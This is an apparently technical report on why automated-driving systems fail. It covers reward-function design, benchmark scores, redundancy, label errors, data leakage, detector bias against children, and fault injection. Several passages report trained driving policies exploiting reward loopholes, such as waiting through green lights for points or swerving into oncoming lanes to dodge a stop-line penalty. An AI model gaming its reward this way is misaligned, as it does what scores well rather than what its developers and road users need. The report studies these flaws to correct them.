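| Is a desired result missing? | A reward that ignores passengers' comfort puts no cost on harsh manoeuvres |
| Does it count the same result twice? | Separate penalties for crashes and repairs both count damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 papers whose authors described the process did so |
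| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of the 10 papers gave all the details |

Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States does. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, but a moderate error would not close so wide a gap. The findings describe research projects and do not show how manufacturers trained the cars they sold.

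Some researchers might defend a low crash penalty early in training, because a network that is penalized too heavily may learn not to move. For example, *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward that consisted only of a collision penalty and produced cars that hardly moved. Knox and colleagues accept a low penalty at first, if designers raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating a driving reward. It also described some of the checks as impractical to do by hand, since nobody can go through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving.

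### Newer rewards and scores

A poorly designed reward can teach a car the wrong behavior. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular reward that gave a simulated car points for keeping the right speed, which at a red light is zero. Because the lights stayed red longer than green, some cars learned to wait through the green and collect more points at the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the older reward with one based on the percentage of the route completed. Lesser offences such as speeding reduce the points earned at that moment, and a collision ends the drive. Waiting at a green light no longer earns extra points because the whole route is worth only 100. Their model scored 64 on a simulator benchmark, 42 points more than a model trained with the older reward, although both received perfect information about their surroundings.

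The new reward still appears to fail Knox's second check. A collision subtracts one extra point, so a car that crashes halfway keeps about 49 points, while a parked car gets none. The highest-scoring drive is free of crashes, but the reward wrongly scores driving badly above not driving. It may therefore work well for training but poorly represent what the developers want.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes another loophole. The reward penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations inspected, the car avoided the line by driving into the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because the test defined running a red light differently from training.

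The reward function also gave no reward for halting at stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the far more common yield signs. In most of the 117 recorded stop-sign violations, the car had no other vehicle to yield to, but 14 per cent of the violations created a dangerous situation.

Test scores can hide similar problems. The benchmark NAVSIM, a common way to compare driving models, computes a score that *DriveReward* (2026) also uses as a reward:

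PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C)/12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Because the formula multiplies by NC and DAC, good progress cannot make up for a zero in either, as it could if the scores were simply added. But Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise any combined score by exploiting an easy component.

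NAVSIM also judges short plans that start on or near a human driver's path. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested models driving through turns by themselves in realistic simulators. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's, and 86 to 95 per cent of their plans for turns succeeded on NAVSIM. In the simulators, the same models completed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. A team can therefore reach a high target score on NAVSIM with a car that often leaves the road at junctions.

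### Architectures without an independent check

Every network makes errors, so the design has to limit the effect of any single error. Salay and colleagues recommended using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, or a "safety envelope" that restricts the network to actions known to be safe. They also advised against end-to-end networks, because engineers cannot divide them into stable parts and check each one. Developers have since moved toward end-to-end networks, which makes checks outside the network more important.

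*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves automated mode. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as system faults did, and a duplicate computer would have helped only with the system faults. However, the reports are often ambiguous, and a disengagement is not a crash.

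A second channel is useful if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If the second misses one in five of the pedestrians that the first misses, perhaps because both have trouble in fog, both miss one in 5,000. Mobileye's True Redundancy, a design described by Fu and colleagues, is meant to keep errors separate by using only cameras in one channel and only radar and lidar in the other.

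The car then has to decide what to do when the channels disagree. Majority voting works for identical computers but not for different driving programs, because one may plan to brake while another plans to steer around the obstacle, and both plans may be safe. The car can instead drive only where both channels report free space. This reduces the risk of missing an obstacle, but a false detection in either channel can make the car brake unnecessarily.

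Fu and colleagues propose comparing the channels' plans and giving control to the channel with the best safety score. They ran three driving programs in the same simulated scenario and found that switching to another program, even a less advanced one, could sometimes help. They left evaluating their comparison method to later work. Any of these designs also needs more sensors, computing power and testing.

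One relatively simple safeguard is a rule that runs alongside the network. In *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a network chooses the path while a rule limits the speed behind the vehicle ahead. Removing this limit raised at-fault front collisions from 15 to 76 in 433 simulated scenes. However, the rule relies on the same network's estimate of where the vehicle ahead is, so it can correct a plan that is too fast but cannot react to a vehicle the network misses completely.

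### Ambitious goals and hindsight

When assigning a cause to this class, the analyst should use only what the developers knew, or could have calculated, when they approved the design. Otherwise every cause could end up here, because almost any ambitious goal can look unrealistic after an accident. The stopping distance, the limit of five images and the comparison between a crashed and a parked car all meet this condition, since none of them requires a crash. Missing requirements are harder to judge, because an omission often seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

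ISO 21448 asks developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, and one common principle is that the car should be at least as safe as a competent human driver. This goal is unrealistic if the chosen sensors, network and operational design domain (ODD) give the developers no good reason to expect to meet it. A crash alone does not prove that the goal was unrealistic, because a car that meets the standard will still crash occasionally.

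A network's limits are also less fixed than a car's braking distance. *LaWanle* started with a lane-keeping model that completed 19 per cent of the turns in one simulator. Retraining 5 per cent of its parameters raised this to 76 per cent, with no new sensor. But the retrained model still failed about a quarter of the turns in that simulator and about half in the two others. Turning at junctions was therefore a reasonable goal for research but would have been an unrealistic one for a driverless car.

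## Poor training content and other off-line procedures

Off-line procedures can change a network's behaviour without altering the car, as happened when researchers retrained the lane-keeping model to turn at junctions. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) distinguishes limitations that come from a network's "nature", such as its lack of causal reasoning, from those that come from its "nurture", such as biased data, poor labelling or insufficient training. Developers can often correct the latter with better data or training.

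Data go through several steps between collection on the road and the network's release, and an error at any step can affect the deployed network.

| Step | What goes in | What can go wrong | How it shows on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Recordings of traffic | Few or no examples of something in the ODD | The car misses wheelchair users or drives badly in a new city |
| Labelling | Images and labelling instructions | Missing boxes, misplaced boxes, wrong classes | The car ignores people half hidden by parked cars |
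| Splitting | Labelled recordings | Nearly identical images in the training and test sets | The car makes more errors than the test predicted |
| Training | Training set and loss function | The network neglects a small group or copies the wrong cue | The car misses children more often than adults |
| Validation | Test set and acceptance limits | Too few independent cases, or only an average | A weakness that nobody noticed appears in traffic |
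| Release | Approved network | Compression or a different camera changes the outputs | The car makes errors that the approved version did not make |
| Retraining | Old network and new recordings | Old errors return | The car fails after an update in a situation it used to handle |

### Collecting the data

Large datasets can still lack rare objects. If an object appears in 1 of every 100,000 frames (single images from a recording) and the team collects 200,000 frames, it will appear twice on average. The probability that it appears in none of them is

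(1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ e⁻² ≈ 13.5%

With a hundred different objects of this rarity, the team should expect to have no picture of 13 or 14 of them.

This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but a camera that takes ten images a second records the same scene many times. An object that stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames. If it still accounts for 1 frame in 100,000, the car meets it on average only once in 5 million frames. A recording of 200,000 frames, or about five and a half hours, then has about a 96 per cent chance of not containing the object. Hours, places and separate encounters are therefore better measures of a dataset than its number of frames.

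The recordings also have to resemble what the car's sensors will record in use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* calls a difference between the two "domain mismatch" and lists other regions, other cameras and different image processing among its sources. Using several cameras can help if the engineers do it carefully, because the network then learns to handle some variation.

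A dataset's recordings may include a group of people that its labels do not identify. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which describes a pedestrian-detection system for traffic signals, reports that two widely used video datasets, PIE and JAAD, have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. It reports only one known public dataset with all three labels. Without such labels, testers cannot calculate how often a network misses people in these groups.

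### Label errors in driving datasets

For object detection, labellers draw a box around each object and give it a class. A missing box does more damage than a missing image, because training treats everything outside the boxes as background. If the network detects a pedestrian whom the labeller overlooked, the training program counts the detection as an error and adjusts the weights to make similar detections less likely. A few random mistakes may do little harm, but if labellers consistently skip half-hidden people, for example, the network learns not to detect them.

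*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) reports that at least 18 per cent of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, were missing or inaccurate. Several annotators searched 7,481 images for people, and at least eleven others then judged whether each bounding box contained a real human and what the person was doing.

In a larger check a year later, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*) relabelled KITTI, the street dataset Cityscapes and two general image collections. They counted errors in two ways. The loose count includes every object for which at least half of the annotators' answers agreed on the class. The strict count requires 80 per cent agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels. Both counts are expressed as percentages of the number of original labels.

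| Dataset and error | Loose count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, missing box | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| KITTI, misplaced box | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) |
| KITTI, wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes, missing box | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |
| Cityscapes, misplaced box | 2,385 (3.8%) | 1,318 (2.1%) |
| Cityscapes, wrong class | 85 (0.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

The loose figure for KITTI overstates the original labellers' mistakes because it includes objects in "don't care" regions, which they deliberately left unlabelled. The strict count understates the mistakes because it leaves out small objects, which matter a good deal in fast driving. If a camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall is 40 pixels high at about 42 m, just beyond the stopping distance at 72 km/h with a half-second delay. At 108 km/h the car needs 79 m to stop, and at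 that distance the same adult is only about 22 pixels high and would not enter the strict count.

Label errors also distort test results. Three detectors trained on the original KITTI labels scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against those labels, but only about 27 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29 to 39, probably because some of its false detections were real objects that nobody had labelled. It moved from fourth of six detectors to first on KITTI, which could have changed a team's choice of network, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking as largely stable across datasets.

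Correcting labels by hand is slow. The most thorough procedure in the pedestrian check took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box, or more than 60,000 hours for a million boxes. Software can shorten the work by comparing a detector's output with the labels and sending the disagreements to people. But in the same check, even the best methods missed up to 66 per cent of the errors, and careless relabelling could introduce more errors than it removed.

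In the 2026 comparison, sorting the disagreements by the detector's confidence worked better than three specialised methods that had performed well on artificial errors. On Cityscapes, sorting found 44 per cent of the errors, and 28 per cent of the boxes it flagged were real errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on simulated label errors and reports better results than earlier methods on real errors too, but the comparison did not include it.

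### Splitting and leakage

A test on images kept out of training predicts performance on new roads only if the test set is independent of the training set. Leakage, in which information passes between the two sets, breaks this independence.

The easiest way to put near-identical images in both the training and test sets is to divide video frame by frame. If a program randomly assigns 80 per cent of the frames to training, the probability that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. At 20 m/s and ten frames a second, the car moves only 2 m between neighbouring frames, so the network can score well by recognising a street it has almost memorised. Cityscapes avoids this by assigning each city to only one set. The score is usually lower, but it better indicates how the network will perform in a city outside its training data.

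Leakage can also build up through repeated testing. If 20 versions of a network all truly miss 2 per cent of pedestrians, with misses that fall at random, the best of them will appear to miss only about 1.5 per cent on a test set of 3,000 pedestrians. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* reports that reusing a test set in this way can make the estimate of performance unreliable, though it does not necessarily lead engineers to choose the wrong version. The remedy is to keep a test set hidden from the developers and use it rarely.

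### How a low average hides a dangerous group

Perception networks, like the imitation models described earlier, usually learn by minimising an average loss. Machine-learning engineers call this average the empirical risk:

R(f) = (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here f is the network, xᵢ is an image with label yᵢ, and L and N are again the loss and the number of examples. Every example has weight 1/N, so a group of people influences training roughly in proportion to its share of the data.

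The same arithmetic applies to an average miss rate. If a group makes up 50 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set (0.5 per cent) and the network misses 20 of them (40 per cent), those misses add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the network misses 2 per cent of everyone else, the overall rate is about 2.2 per cent. Lowering the rate for everyone else from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent would improve the average about as much as detecting every member of the small group.

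*Deep Learning Safety Concerns* points out that empirical risk reflects how often a situation occurs in the data, but not how severe the harm could be, unless engineers add that. It gives the example of mistaking a person for road, which is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Engineers can give dangerous errors more weight or show the network some examples more often. To raise the 0.5 per cent group to a tenth of the total weight, they would have to count each member about 22 times. With only a few pictures of the group, however, the network may memorise them.

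### Which pedestrians detectors miss

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) concluded that the detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight deep-learning detectors on four sets of street images. They labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults.

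Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians (2.9 per cent) were children, so the overall miss rate was about 24.3 per cent, barely half a point above the rate for adults. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have had no reason to suspect that the detectors missed nearly half the children.

At night, the average miss rates rose to 63 per cent for children and 38 per cent for adults, though the figure for children is uncertain because the dedicated night dataset contained only 68 of them. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they appear smaller in the image. If that is the main reason, a better camera might help more than additional pictures of children. The study did not compare children and adults of the same size in pixels, so it cannot show whether size is the main reason.

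A more accurate detector may have a larger relative gap between its miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1 per cent of children and 5.2 per cent of adults, a ratio of 5.0. MGAN missed 46.5 per cent of children and 33.6 per cent of adults, a ratio of 1.4. A limit on the ratio alone would have favoured MGAN, even though it missed more children and more adults. An acceptance limit should therefore apply to each group's own miss rate.

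The most recent large test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of posture by running eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. With detections below a confidence score of 0.25 ignored, the average miss rate was 22.5 per cent. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for pedestrians with their legs together than for those with their legs apart or bent. For people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, it was 3.0 points higher than for people seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than for those seen from behind.

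When something hid a joint of the lower body, such as a knee, the miss rate rose by about 21 points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. Parked cars often hide the lower bodies of people standing behind them. The differences between postures remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded pedestrians shorter than 110 pixels, so small size does not explain them.

Rarity may not explain these gaps either. Three quarters of the pedestrians in the test images had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than pedestrians with bent elbows. The proportions in the training images may have been different, but the result suggests that adding more examples of rare cases will not close every gap.

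Both studies tested published detectors on single images. A car that combines successive images with radar or lidar would probably miss fewer people, so the percentages do not apply to vehicles on the road.

### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also learn the wrong thing from plentiful, correctly labelled data. In the classic example, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells from earlier research, a network that sees both the road and the dashboard learns to imitate a human driver. An indicator light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes and stays on until the braking stops, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, because a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may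 never start braking.

A test on recordings would not reveal the problem, because the human driver in the recording has already switched the light on. The engineers have to let the network drive, at first in a simulator.

Modern end-to-end models can similarly rely too heavily on the car's own speed and recent movement, known as its ego status. A car usually keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites a finding that a simple network using ego status could outperform much more complex driving models. Training to minimize average loss encourages this shortcut. After braking at 7 m/s² for one second, a car is 3.5 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. If emergency braking occurs in one of 10,000 examples, ignoring it adds only 0.35 mm to the average one-second position error.

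In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call the result driving "by inertia". They accept that datasets dominated by straight driving make it worse, but blame the architecture, which mixes ego status into the description of the scene early on. Their model processes the scene without ego status in one branch, uses ego status in another and combines the two at the end. They report that this greatly reduces the dependence on ego status. If they are right, inadequate design is part of the cause, and the data team could not fix the problem alone.

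Other developers change the training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how ChauffeurNet, an early imitation model, was trained with the car's past motion randomly withheld so that the network could not always rely on it. Withholding it entirely would discard useful information, since the right moment to brake depends on the car's speed.

Some researchers hoped that networks would choose better cues if they explained their decisions in words. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested this with vision-language models, which process images and text together. They trained each of five models on accident videos twice, with and without a step in which the model considers what would have prevented the accident. In the model that changed most, correct decisions to stop rose from 22 to 46 per cent of the cases that called for stopping.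 Correct decisions to keep going fell from 59 to 45 per cent, which means that much of the gain came from greater caution.

Oh and Lee then masked objects in the videos. People changed their decisions only when the mask covered the cause of the accident, but the models changed theirs about as often when it covered something irrelevant as when it covered the cause. A plausible explanation from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network used the right cue. Masking objects tests this more directly, and developers can do it before release.

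### How much a successful test proves

Even a test without a single miss leaves some uncertainty. If a network's true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

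If a network misses no pedestrians in 3,000 independent trials, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 0.1 per cent, or one in 1,000. To show a miss rate below one in a million, the network would need to pass 3 million independent trials.

As with collection, the number of frames is misleading. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds at ten frames a second, 3,000 frames contain only 60 different people. Counting people instead of frames raises the limit from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Because a network can detect a person in one frame and miss them in the next, the true value may lie in between, but testers cannot assume it is 0.1 per cent.

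When a test set contains few examples of a group, it can't show that a network rarely misses that group. If a network detected all 591 children in the images labelled by Li and colleagues, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate for children would still be about 0.5 per cent. If it detected all 68 children in the night dataset, the limit would be about 4.4 per cent.

The rule also requires the trials to represent the conditions in which the car will drive, so 3,000 successes in sunshine do not show that the network works in fog. If a team finds one miss, retrains the network on that case and runs the same 3,000 trials again, it cannot claim a perfect result, because the trials are no longer independent of the training.

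### Filling gaps in the data

A coverage criterion is a rule about which situations a dataset must contain. The team lists attributes of the ODD, such as weather, light and type of road user, and requires examples of each value or combination. Ten attributes with four values each have more than a million combinations, which is too many to collect. If the team requires only every pair of values, such as "rain" with "wheelchair user", there are 720 pairs to cover. Checking pairs would reveal, for example, that a dataset has no pedestrians with umbrellas in low sun, but could still miss a problem that needs three conditions at once.

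Coverage has limits because nobody can list every property that matters to a network. One picture in each category may also satisfy the coverage rule without teaching the network much. A coverage report can show that wheelchair users are missing from the data, but not whether the network recognises them once they are added.

Once the team knows what is missing, it can look for it. If cars meet a particular situation once per 1,000 km, collecting 3,000 separate encounters by ordinary driving takes about 3 million km. Sending cars to places where the situation is common takes far less driving. Searching existing recordings with a network takes even less effort, but it tends to find examples that the network already recognises and miss the ones most useful for training it. Targeted collection also changes the proportions in the data, so the team needs one test set with realistic proportions,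 to estimate performance on the road, and another with enough examples of each important group.

Synthetic (computer-generated) images can show situations that would be dangerous or expensive to record, and the program that generates them also supplies their labels. Engineers can use them to test the effect of changing one detail at a time, such as a pedestrian's clothing. However, a network may learn features of synthetic images that do not occur in real ones, a problem called domain mismatch. If a network scores better on synthetic images of wheelchair users, that is a reason to test it on photographs of real wheelchair users, and the decision to release it should depend on that test.

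### Release, retraining and the return of old errors

Before release, engineers often compress a network so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer. One method is pruning, which removes some of its connections. Pavlitska and colleagues note that such optimisations usually reduce accuracy or robustness to some extent. The loss may be small on average but larger for a group of inputs that depends on a few connections. The final tests therefore have to use the compressed network with the production car's camera and image processing.

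Retraining creates a further risk because a network uses the same weights to detect children, cyclists and lorries, and adjusting them for one can affect the others. If engineers continue training on new images alone, errors on the old images no longer count in the empirical risk, and the network can lose what it learned from them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the old images in the training set reduces the problem but does not remove it. For instance, doubling the dataset with night images that show no children halves the share of images with children, and with it their weight in the empirical risk.

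An updated network can make fewer errors overall and still perform worse in some situations. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and cyclists, and the new one misses 80. The new version might have corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 50 new ones. If most of the new errors involve cyclists at junctions, the update could make the car more dangerous there.

In the posture study, Khoshkdahan and colleagues retrained a general detector, YOLOv12-S, on pedestrian images. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the disadvantage of people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. At a threshold of 0.25, the published gaps and group sizes imply that the miss rate for side views rose from about 21 to about 27 per cent. With no threshold, it fell from about 6 to 4 per cent. Whether retraining made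 the detector worse at side views therefore depends on the threshold, so engineers have to compare the two versions at the threshold the car will use.

Regression tests are the usual protection against new errors after an update. Engineers run every new version on a collection of cases that earlier versions handled correctly and past failures that have since been fixed. They examine each new error and limit how many are allowed in each important group of cases. Requiring no new errors would block almost every update, since two trained networks rarely make the same mistakes. A practical rule might allow a few new misses of distant pedestrians but none of people within the stopping distance.

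Regression tests cover only the cases engineers include. Once a network has been trained on a recording of a past failure, passing the test on that recording may show only that the network has memorised it. Engineers therefore need new recordings of the same kind of situation, with different people, streets and lighting. Even if the network misses none of 200 such cases, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its miss rate is still 1.5 per cent, so regression tests are better at detecting a returning error than at proving that none has returned.

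## System faults, foreseeable events and on-line procedures

A neural network that has passed all its tests still has to run for years on a computer that heats up and vibrates, using cameras that collect dirt. It also has to handle roadworks and junctions where the traffic lights have lost power. Engineers can predict most of these problems but cannot prevent them all, so they write on-line procedures for the car to follow while driving. The car detects a problem, judges how serious it is, and then drives more cautiously, hands over to a person or stops.

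### Sensor and timing faults

Dirt on a camera can make false objects appear as well as hide real ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an obstruction on a car's rear camera, such as an insect landing on the lens. The software that combines the camera images into a surround view then showed a giant fly apparently blocking the car's surroundings.

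Miscalibration makes the system misjudge where real objects are. A temperature change or a knock can turn a camera slightly on its mounting, while the software still assumes the old angle. At 50 m, an error of 5 degrees shifts a pedestrian's estimated position sideways by 50 × tan 5°, or about 4.4 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

A timing fault makes a correct result out of date. If an overloaded processor delivers its result 0.58 seconds late, a car crossing at 54 km/h is 8.7 m beyond its reported position.

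Nascimento and colleagues tested such errors in 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. Five other vehicles had the right of way, and the car had to find a safe gap between them. In 9,661 runs, the researchers distorted the vehicle positions that perception passed to the control software. Missed vehicles, blind regions, shifted angles and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds all significantly raised the odds of a collision.

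Phantom vehicles also raised the odds of a collision, so false detections are not always safe errors. Wrong distances reduced the gap to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase the odds of a collision. In about half of those runs, the error made vehicles seem nearer than they were, which may partly explain the weaker effect. The experiment covers one junction and includes very large errors, such as a camera turned by 25 degrees, so it helps show which errors matter there but not how often they would cause a crash in traffic.

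The effect of lost images varies greatly between manoeuvres. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software runs on a real onboard computer while a simulator supplies the road. The table gives the percentage of drives that a car with separate perception, planning and control completed successfully.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
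|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

Although an unsuccessful drive is not necessarily a crash, the results suggest a simple on-line procedure in which the car counts lost images and stops overtaking once the loss passes a low limit. It may still follow other vehicles.

The risk also depends on whether images are lost in bursts, not only on the average loss rate. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, five missed images in a row were enough to create a hazard. If a camera takes ten images a second and loses each with an independent probability of 10 per cent, it loses five in a row about once every three hours. A loose cable that cuts out whenever the car vibrates can cause five losses in a row much sooner, even at the same average rate.

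### From a flipped bit to the brake command

A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes the number by about 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

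Suppose a bit flips while the network is processing an image of a pedestrian. One intermediate result becomes far too large, and the next layers may discard it or spread it through the rest of the calculation. If it spreads, the score for "pedestrian" might fall from 0.9 to 0.2, and the detector leaves the person out of its list for that image. Tracking software, which links detections from one image to the next, keeps the person's entry for a short time, so the planner continues to command braking. A tenth of a second later, the network processes a new image correctly, and the error is gone without having affected the car.

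The same bit flip in a stored weight is more dangerous because the network uses that weight for every image. The pedestrian's score may stay low until the tracking software stops tracking them and the planner releases the brakes. A flip in the brake command bypasses both the network and the tracking software, so only the brake system's own checks can catch it.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) give similar reasons why most faults have no effect on safety. The software recalculates its outputs many times a second, sensor fusion and smoothing in the controller dampen isolated errors, and most moments in a drive leave enough room for a small mistake. Yuan and Kurdahi also found that bit flips in perception reduced the success rate the least, those in planning reduced it more, and those in control reduced it the most.

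Many computers protect their memory with an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits alongside the data. A common version can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect, but not correct, two. The code does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### Random and selected faults

In a fault-injection experiment, engineers introduce faults on purpose and observe how the system responds. Jha and colleagues tested two complete driving systems this way in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. In DriveAV they flipped one or two random bits in the output of the graphics processor's instructions, one fault per run, in 2,400 runs on simulated motorways. The fault silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command in 1.9 per cent of the runs, but the car never became unsafe.

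By the rule of three, if 2,400 runs produce no hazard, the true hazard rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800 at 95 per cent confidence. The software crashed or froze in 7.35 per cent of the runs, far more often than it silently gave a wrong command. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the crashes and freezes but did not test this.

Random faults are an inefficient way to find the dangerous ones, so they also built a method to select them. It starts from the margin

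δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

To predict the margin, Jha and colleagues trained a Bayesian network, a model of how variables such as detected distance, throttle and speed depend on one another. They recorded a fault-free drive, then set one variable at a time to a wrong value. For each change, the model predicted the car's speed and direction at the next time step, and they recalculated the margin from these predictions. They simulated only the faults predicted to be critical.

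They considered 41 types of fault in each of 2,400 scenes, or 98,400 possible faults for one driving scenario. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The model picked out 561 critical faults across three city scenarios in less than four hours, and simulating those took about 54 more hours. Of the 561 faults, 460 led to a hazard. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, for example when the system first registered a pedestrian or began to brake.

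A motorway example shows why timing matters. All vehicles are travelling at 33.5 m/s when another car changes lane in front of the automated car and cuts its margin from 20 m to 2 m. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the automated car crashes.

As a rough calculation, suppose the extra throttle adds 3 m/s² and the software sends 30 commands a second. Each wrong command then adds 0.1 m/s to the speed and about 1 m to the stopping distance under gentle braking of 3.4 m/s². Three wrong commands would use up a margin of 2 m, and about 20 would use up a margin of 20 m.

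DriveAV also has a separate network that detects free space on the road. When Jha and colleagues deleted an obstacle from the list of objects, this network could still keep the car away from the obstacle. Apollo had no such network and was more vulnerable to the same fault.

Faults in the weights need their own experiments because they persist. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system, while it drove in a simulator. They chose pairs because the usual error-correcting code cannot repair two flipped bits at once. OpenPilot has more than 53 billion possible pairs.

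Flipping random sign bits barely changed the car's behaviour. It followed the vehicle ahead too closely in 0.5 per cent of the runs, compared with none without faults, and left its lane in 1 per cent, the same as without faults. A search identified the bits that distorted the predicted path most, and these were then flipped at a vulnerable moment, such as when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. With these flips, the car followed too closely in 42 per cent of 400 runs and left its lane in 76 per cent. On average, the first hazard came 3.6 seconds after the fault.

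The choice of bits mattered more than the timing. Zhao and colleagues still caused lane departures in 68 per cent of runs when they flipped the selected bits at random moments. The comparison with random bit flips somewhat exaggerates the value of the search, because those flips affected only sign bits, while the selected ones could also affect the exponent.

The random test comes closer to an accidental memory error, while the selected faults describe a worst case that would also interest an attacker. Neither result gives the probability of an accident. The usual code at least detects two flipped bits, so a car could remove the error by reloading the weights from a protected copy. It would need a fallback during the reload.

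The results of fault injection also depend on the kind of error engineers inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million simulator hours of fault injection at the level of a graphics processor's logic gates. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors, so an experiment that flips only one bit at a time may misjudge how often faults corrupt the output. Some of the other errors produced infinite or not-a-number (NaN) values, which a simple check can catch.

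### Foreseeable events on the road

A foreseeable event can cause the same wrong output as a system fault, even when every part of the car works. Unlike a bit flip, it usually lasts for many seconds and affects several sensors or vehicles at once. The table lists several such events, with a possible procedure for each and one way that procedure could fail.

| Event | How the car could notice it | Possible response | How the procedure could fail |
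|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain or fog | Shorter lidar range, fewer distant detections | Slow down to match the range | On an empty road, few detections look normal |
| Low sun | Many overexposed pixels | Slow down and rely more on radar or lidar | The planner still waits for the camera to confirm a pedestrian |
| Roadworks | Cones, or lane markings that disagree with the map | Follow the temporary lane or ask for help | The car trusts the old markings |
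| Emergency vehicle | Siren and flashing lights | Make room and stop if necessary | The car stops where the emergency vehicle needs to pass |
| Traffic light without power | The map shows a light, but the camera sees none lit | Treat the junction as one without lights, under local rules | The software reads "no red light" as permission to go |
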